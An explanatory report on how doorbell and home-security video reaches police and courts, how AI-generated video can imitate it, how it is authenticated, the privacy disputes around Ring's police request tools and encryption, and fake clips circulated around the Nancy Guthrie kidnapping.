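# Doorbell and home security video as police evidence when AI can imitate it

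## How home cameras record, and how generated video copies them

Home footage is video from a private person's doorbell or security camera. Police use it to identify suspects, establish when an event happened, and follow a person or car from one street to the next, and prosecutors play it for juries. The best-known brands in the United States are Ring, owned by Amazon, and Nest, owned by Google. Since about 2025, generated video, meaning video made wholly or partly by an AI model instead of a camera, has been able to imitate this footage convincingly. A few seconds of it can cost less than a dollar. This makes authentication more important. Authentication means showing a court that an item of evidence is what the party offering it claims it is. For doorbell video, it depends in large part on how the clip reached the police.

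### From the motion trigger to the exported file

A battery-powered Ring doorbell starts recording when its motion sensor detects someone on the porch. Some models also keep a short running buffer, so the clip begins slightly before the trigger. According to Ring's *Using Pre-Roll and Advanced Pre-Roll*, the buffer on select battery doorbells holds the previous four seconds, though low light can impair it. The owner chooses how long the camera records. Ring's *Adjusting video recording length for battery-powered devices* lists a default of 20 seconds and options from 15 to 120 seconds, and Ring notes that a clip may end early if motion stops while Advanced Motion Detection is on. Nest cameras work in much the same way unless the owner has continuous recording, which Google's *Learn about event and 24/7 video history* describes as a separate kind of history. A genuine clip is therefore usually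 a fragment, and it is not a sign of tampering if the clip opens with someone in mid-step or stops before anything has happened.

Each trigger also adds an entry to a log. Ring's *Using Event History and Event Summary* describes the log as a timeline with icons marking when events happened, sorted into types such as answered and missed rings, motion, people, packages, animals and vehicles. The log is stored in the owner's account, not in the video file. Someone who fabricates a clip can write any time into the file, but to get a matching entry into the log, they would have to break into the company's servers or stage the scene in front of the real camera.

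The camera compresses the clip before it leaves the house. Uncompressed high-definition video at 15 frames a second comes to about 93 megabytes a second, far more than a home connection can upload, so a chip in the camera discards most of the data. It stores a complete picture only occasionally and records what moved or changed in the frames between. It also drops fine detail that viewers seldom miss. At night, when the picture is already noisy, compression smears it into gray blocks. The camera or the company's service also writes metadata, which describes how the video was made, including its time, its encoding settings and sometimes the device. The time of an event may appear in the log, in the metadata and, on many cameras, as text over the picture. The text is the weakest evidence of the time, because any editing program can add it.

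The camera usually uploads video while the event is still happening. Google's *Learn how Nest cameras store recorded video* explains that if the connection fails, some Nest models store up to an hour of events in internal memory and send them once the camera is back online. The camera then deletes its own copy. Google also keeps that memory closed to users "for security reasons". Seizing the camera may therefore give an investigator nothing, since the only full copy is on a server. Power cuts also leave gaps in the footage. The second-generation wired Nest doorbell, for example, does not record while the power is out.

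The server keeps a clip for a limited time. Ring's *Adjusting your video storage time* lists US defaults of 30 days for 4K cameras and 60 days for lower-resolution cameras, and owners can choose any period from one to 180 days. The clip is permanently deleted when that period ends, the subscription lapses, or the owner deletes it, although the Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* notes that under Ring's privacy policy, deleted recordings may stay on the company's systems for up to 72 hours. A new storage setting applies only to later videos, so an owner who hears on day 29 of a 30-day period that the police want a clip has to download it to keep it.

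Ring lets owners save one clip at a time from the app, or several at once from its website, which provides them as time-stamped .mp4 files in a .zip archive. This first export, before anyone trims, re-encodes or screen-records it, is the native file. Owners can also send a link to a clip. Deleting the video from the account does not unshare it, so a shared copy may remain after the original is gone.

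Most people, though, text the clip, post it, or film the phone screen with another phone instead of sending a neighbor or detective the native file. Carriers limit the size of multimedia messages, so the phone often compresses the clip a second time, and much of the metadata is lost. Social media platforms also compress video and strip its metadata, as the journalism institute Poynter (2026) warns reporters, and a screen recording does the same. The recipient gets a small, blurry video with no record of its origin. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review of the technical literature, that re-encoding a fake at the end of production often hides the obvious signs that it was generated. A genuine clip and a generated one are therefore harder to tell apart after both have passed through a messaging app.

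### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools can show that a file has not changed. The simpler one is a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. The string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, though the two words differ by only one bit. A video of millions of bytes also produces a 64-character hash. If a detective notes the hash on the day she collects a clip, she can show a year later that the court is watching the same file.

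A hash can only reveal changes made after it was recorded. A fake video has a hash like any other file, and someone who can replace both the file and its recorded hash can avoid a mismatch. A digital signature solves part of this problem. The signer, such as a camera company, holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes the clip's hash, combines it with the secret key and attaches the result to the file as a signature. Anyone can then recompute the hash and use the public key to check it against the signature. If the file has changed at all since it was signed, the check fails. A forger can compute the new hash but cannot make a matching signature without the secret key.

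Ring has put a seal of this kind on downloaded videos since December 2025. Trimming a few seconds or changing the brightness breaks the seal, according to Engadget's *Ring can now verify if a video has been altered*. The check cannot show what changed, as Government Technology's *Can Ring tell you if a video has been altered?* also points out. C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed records of origin and editing to media files, relies on the same two tools. A valid signature is strong evidence that the file is as the signer left it, but a missing or broken one is weak evidence of anything, since a neighbor who shortens a clip before texting it breaks the seal just as a forger would.

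### How a model makes a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models. Gazis and colleagues describe these models as learning how noise gradually corrupts real data, then learning to reverse the process step by step. For video, developers start with a very large collection of clips with written descriptions and gradually add random noise to each clip until only static remains. They train a neural network to remove the noise, using the description as a guide, and the network learns which moving images match which words.

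To make a new clip, the program starts from random static and a prompt, such as "doorbell camera at night, a man in a hood tries the door handle". It removes the static a little at a time, using associations learned in training to bring the picture closer to the prompt. It works on all the frames of a segment together, which keeps the door and the porch steps from drifting between frames. To save computing power, it usually does this on a compact numerical summary of the video, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Newer models generate the sound along with the picture.

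A photograph can replace part of the prompt. The model uses it as the opening frame, or as a reference for a face or a house, and generates the movement. This matters for evidence because someone can use a picture of a real porch to fake an event at a real address. Forgers previously needed a genuine recording to alter. Gazis and colleagues describe this as a change from "evidence tampering" to "event fabrication".

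Arena (2026), a site that ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare their output, listed 51 text-to-video models on December 1, 2026. The table shows several of the leaders and two older models that people used to make many of the fake doorbell clips of 2025.

| Generator | Maker | Arena rating | Median cost per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 1,541 | $0.70 |
| Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | 1,505 | $1.54 |
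| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | SpaceXAI | 1,487 | $0.96 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1,487 | $2.31 |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 1,456 | $0.80 |
| Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI | 1,368 | $0.80 |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 1,364 | $3.20 |

The votes measure general appeal, not skill at imitating a porch camera, but the order shows how fast the field has moved. Sora, which many people still associate with fake doorbell video, has largely left the market. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26, 2026, as the end of the app and September 24 as the cutoff for developers who used the model through their own software. Gemini Omni has replaced Veo in Google's Gemini app. Google advertises that it makes ten-second clips with sound and accepts up to five photographs. Seedance 2.5 produces 30 seconds of video in one pass and takes up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten audio clips as reference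 material, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). It can also edit a chosen moment of an existing video, so it can be used to alter real footage as well as to invent scenes.

Sora's closure did little to limit supply, partly because some strong models are now open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them privately. One, MiniMax H3, ranked second in a summer 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which compares how well models animate a still picture. Google explains in *Introducing Gemini Omni* that it marks every Omni video with SynthID, an invisible watermark that its own tools can read, but nobody can enforce such a watermark on a model that runs on the user's own machine.

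### Why the doorbell look is easy to copy

Doorbell camera video is unusually easy for AI to imitate. The lens is wide and never moves, so the model does not have to render the house from a shifting viewpoint. The fixed camera also removes a clue that viewers have learned to use, because AI-generated handheld shots tend to glide too smoothly, according to VnExpress' *5 simple ways to spot a fake AI video*. Low frame rates make real people move a little jerkily, so the same jerkiness in a generated clip looks normal. Infrared night video has no color and little texture, which leaves less detail to imitate, and heavy compression hides the remaining flaws. A clip of 10 or 20 seconds does not look odd, since real ones are often that short.

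Creators of AI video deliberately imitate night-vision cameras, dashcams and home security feeds because poor quality hides warped limbs and vanishing objects, according to the technology news site Techweez (2025). The site added that people trust surveillance footage because it seems candid and unedited. The two reasons reinforce each other, since a blurred hand that would look like a mistake in a film trailer looks normal in doorbell video.

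The best-known example is an eight-second clip of rabbits on a trampoline. A TikTok account posted it on July 27, 2025, with a caption about checking "the home security cam" and a tag for Ring. It drew more than 57 million views in a day, according to *Fact Check* (2025) by Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, and eventually more than 240 million, according to Outside magazine. Lead Stories went through the clip slowly and found that one of the six rabbits there at the start merges into its neighbor at the fifth second, and another changes shape near the end. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford research center, attributed the clip's success to its ordinariness, writing that it "did not feel extraordinary" but believable.

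Some fakes include a camera company's logo. A 2025 clip of a dog bringing a bear home to a porch has a Ring logo at the right of the picture, and Tereszcuk (2025), in *Fact Check*, pointed out a small Veo watermark in the lower corner of the same frame. The video spread despite the watermark. A clip of a bull shark beside a dock in Cape Coral, Florida, carried an AI notice on Instagram, TikTok and Facebook, but Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) still had reason to debunk it in October 2026. Time overlays are just as easy to fake. That same month, a post on X presented a still picture as a time-stamped surveillance image from outside the home of James Talarico, a Texas politician. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found a watermark showing that the picture came from OpenAI's tools.

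The methods used to make mostly harmless animal clips can also produce fake crime footage. Early in 2026, a Poynter journalist used Sora to make a realistic doorbell video of a masked assailant in a few minutes. A reporter using Sora 2 took less than a minute to make body-camera footage of police arresting a dark-skinned man in a store. A scholar quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) used that example to show how such clips could incriminate members of minorities. Polished work still takes longer. A creator in Egypt told Outside that a 15-second wildlife clip can take him several hours of repeated attempts and sound design. But he is trying to entertain a large audience, and someone who wants to mislead one police officer for one afternoon may need much less polish.

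### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who receives a doorbell clip can mistake a fake for a real recording. The police may then look for a burglar who does not exist, or arrest a real person whose face was copied into the clip from a photograph.

Viewers can also make the opposite error and reject a genuine clip, even without a forger involved. After some days of watching generated animals, the Outside writer could no longer pick out the real ones. Briefly's *AI can now fake the videos we trust most*, an aggregator's summary of a news article, mentions a verified security-camera clip of a coyote on a trampoline that circulated among near-identical generated ones. Such doubt helps anyone embarrassed by a real recording, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Poynter reports that politicians and even police have learned to dismiss pictures as fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash,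 the company's lawyers argued unsuccessfully that a video was a deepfake. The Colorado scholar worried more about this tactic than about the fakes, since jurors who hear the argument often enough may stop giving video any weight.

Rules that keep out more fake video also tend to keep out more genuine video. A police department that accepted only native files with a valid signature would reject nearly every crude fake, but it would also reject a genuine clip that a neighbor had trimmed and sent by text.

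## Ring's Community Requests and the other ways police get home footage

A detective can rarely insist on a native file, because she does not control how a clip reaches her. An owner may hand it over at the door, a stranger may post it online, or the camera company may release it under a warrant. Each route leaves a different record of where the video came from. Ring has also changed its system for police to request footage from camera owners more than once since 2021, partly under pressure from people who think police already get too much footage.

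### How Ring's channel changed

In 2017, Ring launched Neighbors, an app where residents post about local crime and safety. Police used it to ask for footage. In 2021, after mounting criticism, Ring made those requests public through a tool called Request for Assistance, according to the ABA Journal. Anyone could then look up an agency's past requests on its profile, as Ring explained in ITPro's *Amazon’s Ring now requires police to request doorbell videos publicly*.

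Ring ended its Request for Assistance tool in January 2024. On January 24, Eric Kuhn, who ran Neighbors at the time, wrote that agencies could keep posting safety tips and updates but could no longer use the tool to "request and receive video in the app" (Kuhn, 2024, *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post*). The Associated Press (2024) noted that the company gave no reason. Police officials in Santa Monica, California, expected some effect on their investigations (Casuso, 2024, *Ring Discontinues App Police Use to Request Video Footage*).

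A replacement took about 19 months to arrive. Ring's chief executive, Jamie Siminoff, left the company in 2023 (WBUR, 2025) but had returned by April 22, 2025, when he announced a partnership with Axon, which sells police body cameras and software for storing digital evidence (Siminoff, 2025). Ring began rolling out the replacement, Community Requests, in the United States on September 4 (Ring, 2025). Police now write the request in Axon's software, and the video goes into Axon's storage.

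In October 2025, Ring and Flock Safety, a company whose cameras log license plates for police, announced that agencies using Flock's software would also be able to send Community Requests. They canceled the plan on February 12, 2026, though Ring's link with Axon remained in place. Ring (2026) and Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) both state that the integration never launched and that Flock received no video from Ring customers. Ring cited the time and resources the work would need, while Flock Safety's *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026) credited talks with customers, public officials and community groups. The cancellation followed an outcry over a Super Bowl commercial in which a network of Ring cameras finds a lost dog. The feature shown, Search Party, was unrelated to Flock, and Fortune (2026) noted that Ring did not give the commercial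 as a reason.

### One request, step by step

A city detective trying to trace a car after a hit-and-run can send a Community Request only if her department has both a verified Neighbors account and an Axon Evidence account. Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests* limits the service to local agencies, meaning city and county police and fire departments, so a federal agency cannot publish a request. Each agency may request footage only for its own investigations.

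To make a request, a detective marks the area on a map, sets the dates and times she wants, describes the incident, and adds her contact details and an investigation code. Ring reviews the text before publishing it. According to Ring's *Community Request*, its rules for agencies, she must name a specific type of incident and cannot post about general suspicious activity. If she describes a suspect by race, height, age or sex, she must add two distinctive features, such as clothing or a vehicle. Once the request is public, she cannot edit or delete it.

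Neighbors app users in the area see the post in their feed, and Ring owners there also get a push notification and an email. Residents without a Ring camera can comment on the post or contact the detective, and anyone who sees it can share it with people outside the area. The detective does not learn how many people the post reached, because Ring does not tell agencies how many cameras or users an area has.

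An owner who wants to help opens the request and looks through her recordings from the period, which she can search for something like "blue sedan". The clips she selects go straight to Axon Evidence, which keeps an audit trail. Ring automatically sends the detective her home address and the email address on her account. She cannot take the video back afterward. The address is useful evidence of which street the camera is on. Police can also use these details to call her as a witness or to identify her account if they later want a warrant.

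Ring has no button for refusing a request, so owners decline by ignoring it. Ring does not tell the agency who saw the post and did not respond. Owners can also switch off the emails. Anyone who would rather not use the upload tool can phone or email the detective.

Owners have 60 days to respond to a request, but Ring keeps 4K video for 30 days by default, so an owner who finds the request in the sixth week may no longer have the video.

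Submitting a fake video is harder through Community Requests than by text, because the owner chooses from recordings already in her Ring account, where a forger cannot easily plant a generated file. But the same post lists the detective's phone number and email address, which anyone can use to send any file. Two clips sent in response to one request may therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

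### Doorsteps, volunteers and social media

Ring presents Community Requests as a replacement for going door to door, which it calls "analog and inefficient". Knocking takes longer, but it lets an officer see the camera in place, check its field of view, and watch the clip in the owner's app before anyone copies it. It also means owners have to refuse in person, whereas they can decline a Community Request without facing an officer.

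Many owners offer clips without being asked, and how they send them affects how easily police can trace the video to its source. Ring tells customers that when an owner creates a share link, it makes a copy in its own cloud that anyone with the link can view and download. An investigator who downloads that copy gets it from Ring's servers, while a clip sent by text message has no such connection to its source. A clip on social media is harder still to trace, because the person who posted it may not own the camera. Police then have to trace the video through the poster to a house before they can ask for the original.

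Police may also seek more footage after an owner volunteers some. Alfred Ng reported one such case for Politico, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Erosion of Personal Privacy Through Expansive Warrants and Home Surveillance*. Police investigating a neighbor asked a Ring owner named Larkin for video from 5 to 7 p.m. on one October evening. He sent clips of a car that had passed more than 12 times. The police then asked for footage from the whole day. A week later, Ring notified him that it had received a warrant, signed by a local judge, for footage from more than 20 cameras.

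### Warrants, subpoenas and emergencies

The information police can get from Ring itself depends on the kind of legal demand they make. Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* separate content, such as video, from non-content information, such as an owner's name, address, email, billing details and some usage records. Ring may release both in response to a search warrant, which a judge issues after finding probable cause. It does not release video in response to a subpoena, which usually involves no substantive review by a judge. Ring objects to demands it considers too broad, such as a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city.

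Ring accepts these demands only through an Amazon website, and an officer new to the site may wait two business days or more for approval. Police can ask Ring to preserve records for 90 days and then for 90 more, which can stop a clip from expiring while they apply for a warrant. Ring tells the owner before it hands over any records, unless the law forbids that or Ring sees clear signs that someone has used its products illegally.

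Ring also tells police that its records are "self-authenticating", meaning that a court should accept them without testimony from a Ring employee. This makes the company's copy of a video convenient for prosecutors. But Ring says it does not provide expert testimony, which is a problem if a defendant says the video is fake, because no Ring engineer will come to court as an expert to explain how the camera works.

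Ring's earliest published figures are the most detailed. Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* (2020) gave these totals for 2019:

| Type of demand | Received | Everything provided | Part provided | Nothing provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrants | 536 | 287 | 136 | 113 |
| Subpoenas | 162 | 48 | 22 | 92 |
| Other court orders | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Requests from outside the US | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

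National security requests are counted separately, and US law lets Ring report them only as a range, from 0 to 249. About 79% of the warrants produced at least some information, compared with 43% of the subpoenas. Ring did not necessarily fight the warrants that produced nothing, since the recordings may have expired or never existed.

Ring counted 3,147 legal demands in 2021, more than four times the 737 in the table. According to the privacy association IAPP, that was 65% more than in 2020, search warrants made up more than 85% of the demands, and police also made 2,774 requests to preserve accounts that year. In the first half of 2023, Ring received more than 2,000 government requests and handed over video in response to about 40% of them.

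Google discloses much less about cameras. Its smart-home business reported about 300 requests between 2015 and the autumn of 2018, according to a news report quoted in Dissent's *Smart Home Surveillance* (2018). Google's current data, charted up to 2025 in *Google User Data Requests*, list requests by country and legal process. They have a separate category for business cloud customers but none for cameras, so outsiders cannot tell how many requests concerned doorbells.

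Google's rules resemble Ring's. In its *Transparency Report*, Nest promises to check that a warrant is not too broad, to narrow it if necessary, and to notify users when that is appropriate and legal. Google may also hold more data than the owner can see. According to Android Authority, users without a subscription can view only three hours of event previews, but deleted data can remain in backups for longer. Ring, by contrast, says it has no video from owners who had no subscription when the event happened.

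Ring and Google both reserve the right to release video without a warrant or the owner's consent if someone may die or suffer serious physical injury. Google's terms, quoted in Input's *Google could share Nest camera footage with cops without a warrant*, list school shootings, suicide prevention and bomb threats as examples. Ring told Senator Edward Markey that it had released video this way 11 times in the first half of 2022. ITPro's *Amazon gave police departments Ring footage without permission* reports that Ring said it had judged in good faith each time that the danger was imminent. Google said in July 2022 that it had never done this with camera footage but thought it important to keep the option, 9to5Google (2022) reported. Arlo, Apple, Wyze and Eufy said they would require a warrant.

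Eleven releases is a small number compared with thousands of legal demands. Critics object mainly that Ring itself judges the danger in an emergency, with no court reviewing the request first. Ring may also tell the owner only afterward.

### What encryption takes away

End-to-end encryption, which Ring has offered as an option since 2021, prevents police from getting viewable video from the company. The owner's phones, tablets and browsers hold the keys, so Ring cannot decrypt the recordings it stores. Police can still use a warrant to get the owner's name and billing details from Ring. Turning the setting off later does not give police access to older clips through Ring, because the company never had the keys to them. Encryption also disables video search, AI descriptions of events and shared access for other members of the household, which gives most owners a reason to leave it off.

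In August 2026, Ring announced Throw Away the Key Encryption, or TAKE. Amazon began introducing it in phases that September and plans to make it the default for every Ring customer. According to Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), the camera encrypts its video with keys that change every five minutes. Ring receives a copy of the keys so that its servers can run features such as video search, and it stores them in an isolated part of Amazon's cloud. After 24 hours, Ring overwrites its copy using a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, and it keeps no backup. If the owner plays an older clip, her app gives Ring the key for as long as playback takes. Some older cameras cannot encrypt video, so Ring encrypts their footage when it reaches the company's servers.

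In July 2026, Ring's instructions to police said it had access to a device's videos if the owner had a subscription at the time of the event. When Ring announced TAKE in August, it added that it has no access to videos protected by TAKE or end-to-end encryption. During the first day, however, Ring's servers can decrypt a TAKE recording, and Ring keeps police out by controlling which services may use the keys. After that, the encryption itself prevents access. In *Cold TAKE*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) called the system at best a "speed bump". That seems too dismissive of the protection after 24 hours, when a court order to Ring could not recover a key that no longer exists, but it is a fairer description of the first day.

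The change returns the decision to the owner, who can still answer a Community Request, download a clip or give police her phone. But she may be the suspect or, as in the kidnapping of Nancy Guthrie, the missing person. Her copy is also harder to authenticate than one the company produced under a warrant, because someone who may have an interest in the case has handled it. Stronger privacy therefore leaves police without some of the best-documented video and more dependent on files that people send in.

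### How often home footage solves a case

There is little public evidence on this question. Ring's reports list the number of demands and responses, but not whether the cases led to an arrest or conviction. Santa Monica's police predicted "some impact" from losing the old request tool but gave no figure.

Ring's favorite example is the shooting near Brown University in December 2025. Police in Providence, Rhode Island, sent out a Community Request, and within hours seven neighbors had shared 168 videos. Ring reported that police identified a new witness from one of the videos, and that the witness helped them find the suspect's vehicle and solve the case. The account is plausible and shows how useful a fast response can be. However, the video served as a lead to a witness, and officers had 168 clips to go through. Ring also chose this example itself, and nobody has compared it with the requests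 that produced nothing.

Research on video doorbells has mostly examined whether they prevent crime. Garland (2026), in *Studies Show Video Doorbells Might Not Be As Effective As You Think*, reported that studies cast doubt on that. Even if the doubts are right, the footage may still help detectives, because a camera that fails to deter a thief can still record his face.

A useful study would sample similar crimes, not just those that video helped solve. For each crime, researchers would record whether a home camera covered the scene, whether police obtained the video, and whether it changed what they did next. They would also have to account for detectives searching harder for video in serious cases, which are more likely to be solved for other reasons. Until someone does such a study, a police department cannot estimate how many cases it would lose by refusing clips sent by text.

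### The privacy dispute

The companies' main defense is consent. Owners decide whether to share footage and which clips to send, police cannot see who ignored a request, and anyone can read the requests. This is a good answer to the worry that police will pressure owners, since a Community Request puts less pressure on them than an officer at the door.

The owner's consent does not cover the other people in the video, such as a visitor, a delivery driver or a child on the sidewalk. Critics worry most about what happens once many cameras work together. Senator Markey's office (2026) welcomed the end of the Flock deal as a step against an "ever-expanding network of surveillance technologies". Krishnamoorthi (2026), an Illinois congressman, wrote to Ring that Texas authorities had tracked down a woman who had had an abortion by using Flock's 83,000 license plate cameras, some of them in states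 that protect access to abortion. Flock's cameras are not doorbells, and the planned integration would still have let owners choose whether to share footage. But the case shows how police in one state can use a camera network for a purpose that another state's laws reject.

Ring's Search Party feature is on by default, according to Consumer Reports. When someone reports a missing dog or a wildfire, it scans footage from available Ring cameras nearby without asking each owner, though it does ask before sharing anything. Privacy groups fear that Ring could adapt the same search to people. Ring's record adds to the concern, since in 2023 it agreed to a $5.8 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over its failure to keep users' footage private.

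Critics are divided over TAKE. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign that urged Americans to turn off their Ring cameras at Halloween 2026, called the new encryption "a victory" for those who had pressed Ring to change. It still objected to the partnership with Axon because of Axon's ties to US border authorities. Those authorities cannot send a Community Request themselves, but once a local agency has a clip, it controls access and the owner can no longer withdraw the video, so her consent covers only the first transfer.

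Police departments are still joining. The department in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, signed up to Neighbors in August 2026, and *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform* (Raflik, 2026) presented this as another way for residents to stay informed. The two sides are partly arguing about different people, since police and companies focus on owners who want to help and critics focus on passersby who weren't asked for permission.

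### England and Wales

Police in England and Wales get most doorbell video by asking for it, through house-to-house enquiries and public appeals. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 also lets an officer who is lawfully on the premises seize evidence to stop someone from hiding, altering or destroying it. In September 2026, Ring expanded its local alerts and noticeboards in the UK to compete with residents' WhatsApp groups, according to Eastern Eye's *Amazon’s Ring Takes Aim at Neighbourhood WhatsApp Groups* (2026).

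Police outside the United States have a harder time getting footage from Ring. The company directs British forces to a separate Amazon website for Europe and expects foreign police to use legal and diplomatic channels, such as treaties under which countries help with each other's investigations. Ring provided no data in response to any of the 30 foreign requests it processed in 2019. A British detective therefore has even more reason than an American one to start with the owner, and to ask for the native file before the owner sends something else.

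## The doorbell video in the Nancy Guthrie kidnapping

On February 1, 2026, Arizona detectives began looking for Nancy Guthrie, 84, after someone took her from her home outside Tucson. Her daughter Savannah Guthrie co-hosts NBC's morning program *Today*, so the case drew national attention almost at once. Detectives could not ask Nancy Guthrie for the native file from her doorbell camera, and the camera was missing too. Any video of the visitor could only be on Google's servers, and officials at first said no video existed.

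### From the disappearance to the video

A relative dropped Guthrie off at home at 9:48 p.m. on January 31 after dinner and games at a daughter's house, and her doorbell camera disconnected at 1:47 a.m., according to Michigan Public (2026). Fox News reported that one of her cameras detected a person at 2:12 a.m. but recorded nothing. Her family called the police around noon, after she missed a church service. She had left behind her phone and the medicine she depended on, and DNA tests showed some of the blood at the house was hers.

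In the first week, Chris Nanos, the Pima County sheriff, said that the camera had no paid subscription and that newer data had overwritten its recordings. He did not quite give up on them, though, and Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026) quotes him as saying that his department was "not done with that".

When Savannah Guthrie asked the kidnapper for proof that her mother was alive, she mentioned how easily people can manipulate voices and images. Heith Janke, who heads the FBI's Phoenix office, told reporters that because of AI, agents could no longer just trust a video as proof of life, according to Fortune (2026). A police trainer told Michigan Public that in earlier kidnappings, hostages could pose with that day's newspaper to prove they were alive. Police did not report receiving any deepfakes of Nancy Guthrie, and the hoaxes they did receive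 were much simpler. Prosecutors charged a California man with texting the family to ask for bitcoin after he had followed the case on television.

On February 10, FBI director Kash Patel posted images and video from the doorbell camera. They show a person walking up to the door wearing a mask, gloves, a backpack and what looks like a handgun holster. According to Fortune, the person tries to cover the lens with a gloved hand and then blocks it with plants. Investigators later estimated the man's height at 5 feet 9 or 10 inches and identified the backpack as an Ozark Trail model.

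The sheriff's department received almost 5,000 tips in the first hour, according to IBTimes UK's *Nancy Guthrie Update* (2026), but none had led anywhere by mid-February. On the evening the video was released, officers detained a man about 60 miles south of Tucson, then let him go after concluding he was not involved. Genuine video can also lead police to the wrong person, particularly when the person filmed is masked.

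Guthrie is still missing. Investigators had named no suspect by November 1, according to CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026). In August, the sheriff's department announced that human remains had been found about 15 miles from her home but saw no sign of a connection. In September, the task force judged a new ransom text not credible. At the end of October, the department reported that its investigators had gone to Florida to discuss DNA analysis with scientists.

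### How Google recovered the recording

Patel wrote in a statement, which KGUN 9 (2026) published in full, that the video came from "residual data located in backend systems", meaning servers and storage that customers never see. He said the FBI and the sheriff's department had worked with private companies for eight days to recover footage that might be lost, corrupted or inaccessible.

Gold and Stelter, in *How Google played a key role in recovering the video*, cite an unnamed person familiar with the investigation, who said that investigators sent Google a search warrant the week before the release. The company's engineers needed several days to recover the data, and the work was so complex that investigators did not know whether it would succeed. An FBI official wrote on X that the bureau released the images within hours of obtaining them.

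In *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie's smart camera was disconnected* (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026), a retired New York police sergeant offered another explanation for the wait: the FBI had probably held the images back for a couple of days while it tried to identify the man quietly. He was reasoning from experience rather than knowledge of the case, so the FBI official's account is better evidence, although the agencies did not answer questions about who did the recovery work.

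Guthrie did not pay for storage, according to the sheriff, so she could view only the last few hours of events. CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered* gives a range of three to six hours. Even with six hours, a clip recorded just before 1:47 a.m. would have disappeared from her account by 8 a.m., about four hours before her family called the police, so a deputy who opened her app at noon would probably not have found it.

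Deleting a file usually removes only the system's record of where the file is and marks the space as free. The data remain until something overwrites them. Alex Stamos, a security expert, told CBS News that a service might mark a non-subscriber's video for deletion and still hold the file for days. The thief may also have helped preserve the video. Cutting a camera's power stops it from recording over what it has already captured, Jim Jones, who directs the digital forensics program at George Mason University, told Michigan Public.

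Large cloud services also create extra copies of a video as they process it, such as when they compress it or prepare it for viewing, so fragments can remain in several places. Adam Malone, a former FBI cyber specialist, suggested to Gold and Stelter that the Guthrie clip might have been waiting in a queue that Google had not yet cleared. Patrick Jackson, a former NSA data researcher, wondered whether Google's servers had kept the video longer because they detected tampering. Both are informed guesses, and Google told CBS News only that it was assisting the investigation and could not share more.

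The case confirms that Google can hold video that the owner cannot see. Jackson expected police to treat the recovery as a new capability and send Google many more requests. Michelle Dahl, who runs a privacy group called the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Riddle and Liedtke that she welcomed any information that might help find Guthrie but was alarmed by what the recovery meant for privacy. She advised people who need a camera to consider one that does not send video to the cloud.

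Detectives should contact the company at once, even if the owner's app is empty and she has never paid. But a quick request may not be enough. Investigators also asked Google for video from Guthrie's other cameras. According to Phillips (2026), in *Sheriff*, Nanos summarized its answer as "We don't think we can get anything, but we'll try", and compared the work to peeling paint, because removing one layer of images too roughly could destroy the layer underneath. By March, the search had produced thumbnails of several people in the back and side yards over an unspecified period. Sources described nothing suspicious in them, and ABC15's *New images found from Nancy Guthrie's home cameras* (2026) reported that investigators had recovered no other footage from the night of the kidnapping.

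### Fake clips under the case's name

A fake video appeared a week before the real one. On February 3, a Facebook page called Celeb News Today posted what it said was 57 seconds of security footage that police had recovered from a neighbor's house. The page claimed that the footage showed the moment of Guthrie's disappearance at the 25-second mark. Other pages posted versions of the same claim.

Lead Stories checked the clip in three ways. It searched the sheriff's account on X and found that the department had released no such footage. It then compared the road in the clip, which has painted dividing lines, with Google Street View images of Guthrie's street, which has none. Those images dated from 2011, so it also checked news drone footage from February 8, which showed that the street still had no center line. Finally, it examined the police tape in the clip, which was printed with "POICE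 CIOT CROSS POLIE NOSS".

Lead Stories concluded that the video was probably AI-generated or an AI-altered recording of something unrelated. The video also shows police tape, which police would not have put up before the crime. The post sent readers to a website mainly in Vietnamese, and Lead Stories linked it to a Vietnam-based network that uses AI to produce celebrity clickbait.

Not all of these checks will keep working. The argument that the sheriff had released no footage became outdated on February 10, when the real video came out, and better generators can spell "police" correctly. Comparing the video with the actual street is the strongest of the three checks because it depends on facts about a real place, but a forger can pass it by using a photograph of the right street.

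The same network also targeted Guthrie's son-in-law. Posts on February 9 claimed that police had surrounded his home, and one included an AI-generated video. Lead Stories found no news reports of such an operation, and the page that spread the claim listed its managers as being in Vietnam. Nanos later announced that investigators had ruled out Guthrie's family members and their spouses as suspects. Both fakes were aimed at Facebook users, who could not check them against the case file. Neither was a doorbell clip, and there is no public sign that either misled the investigators.

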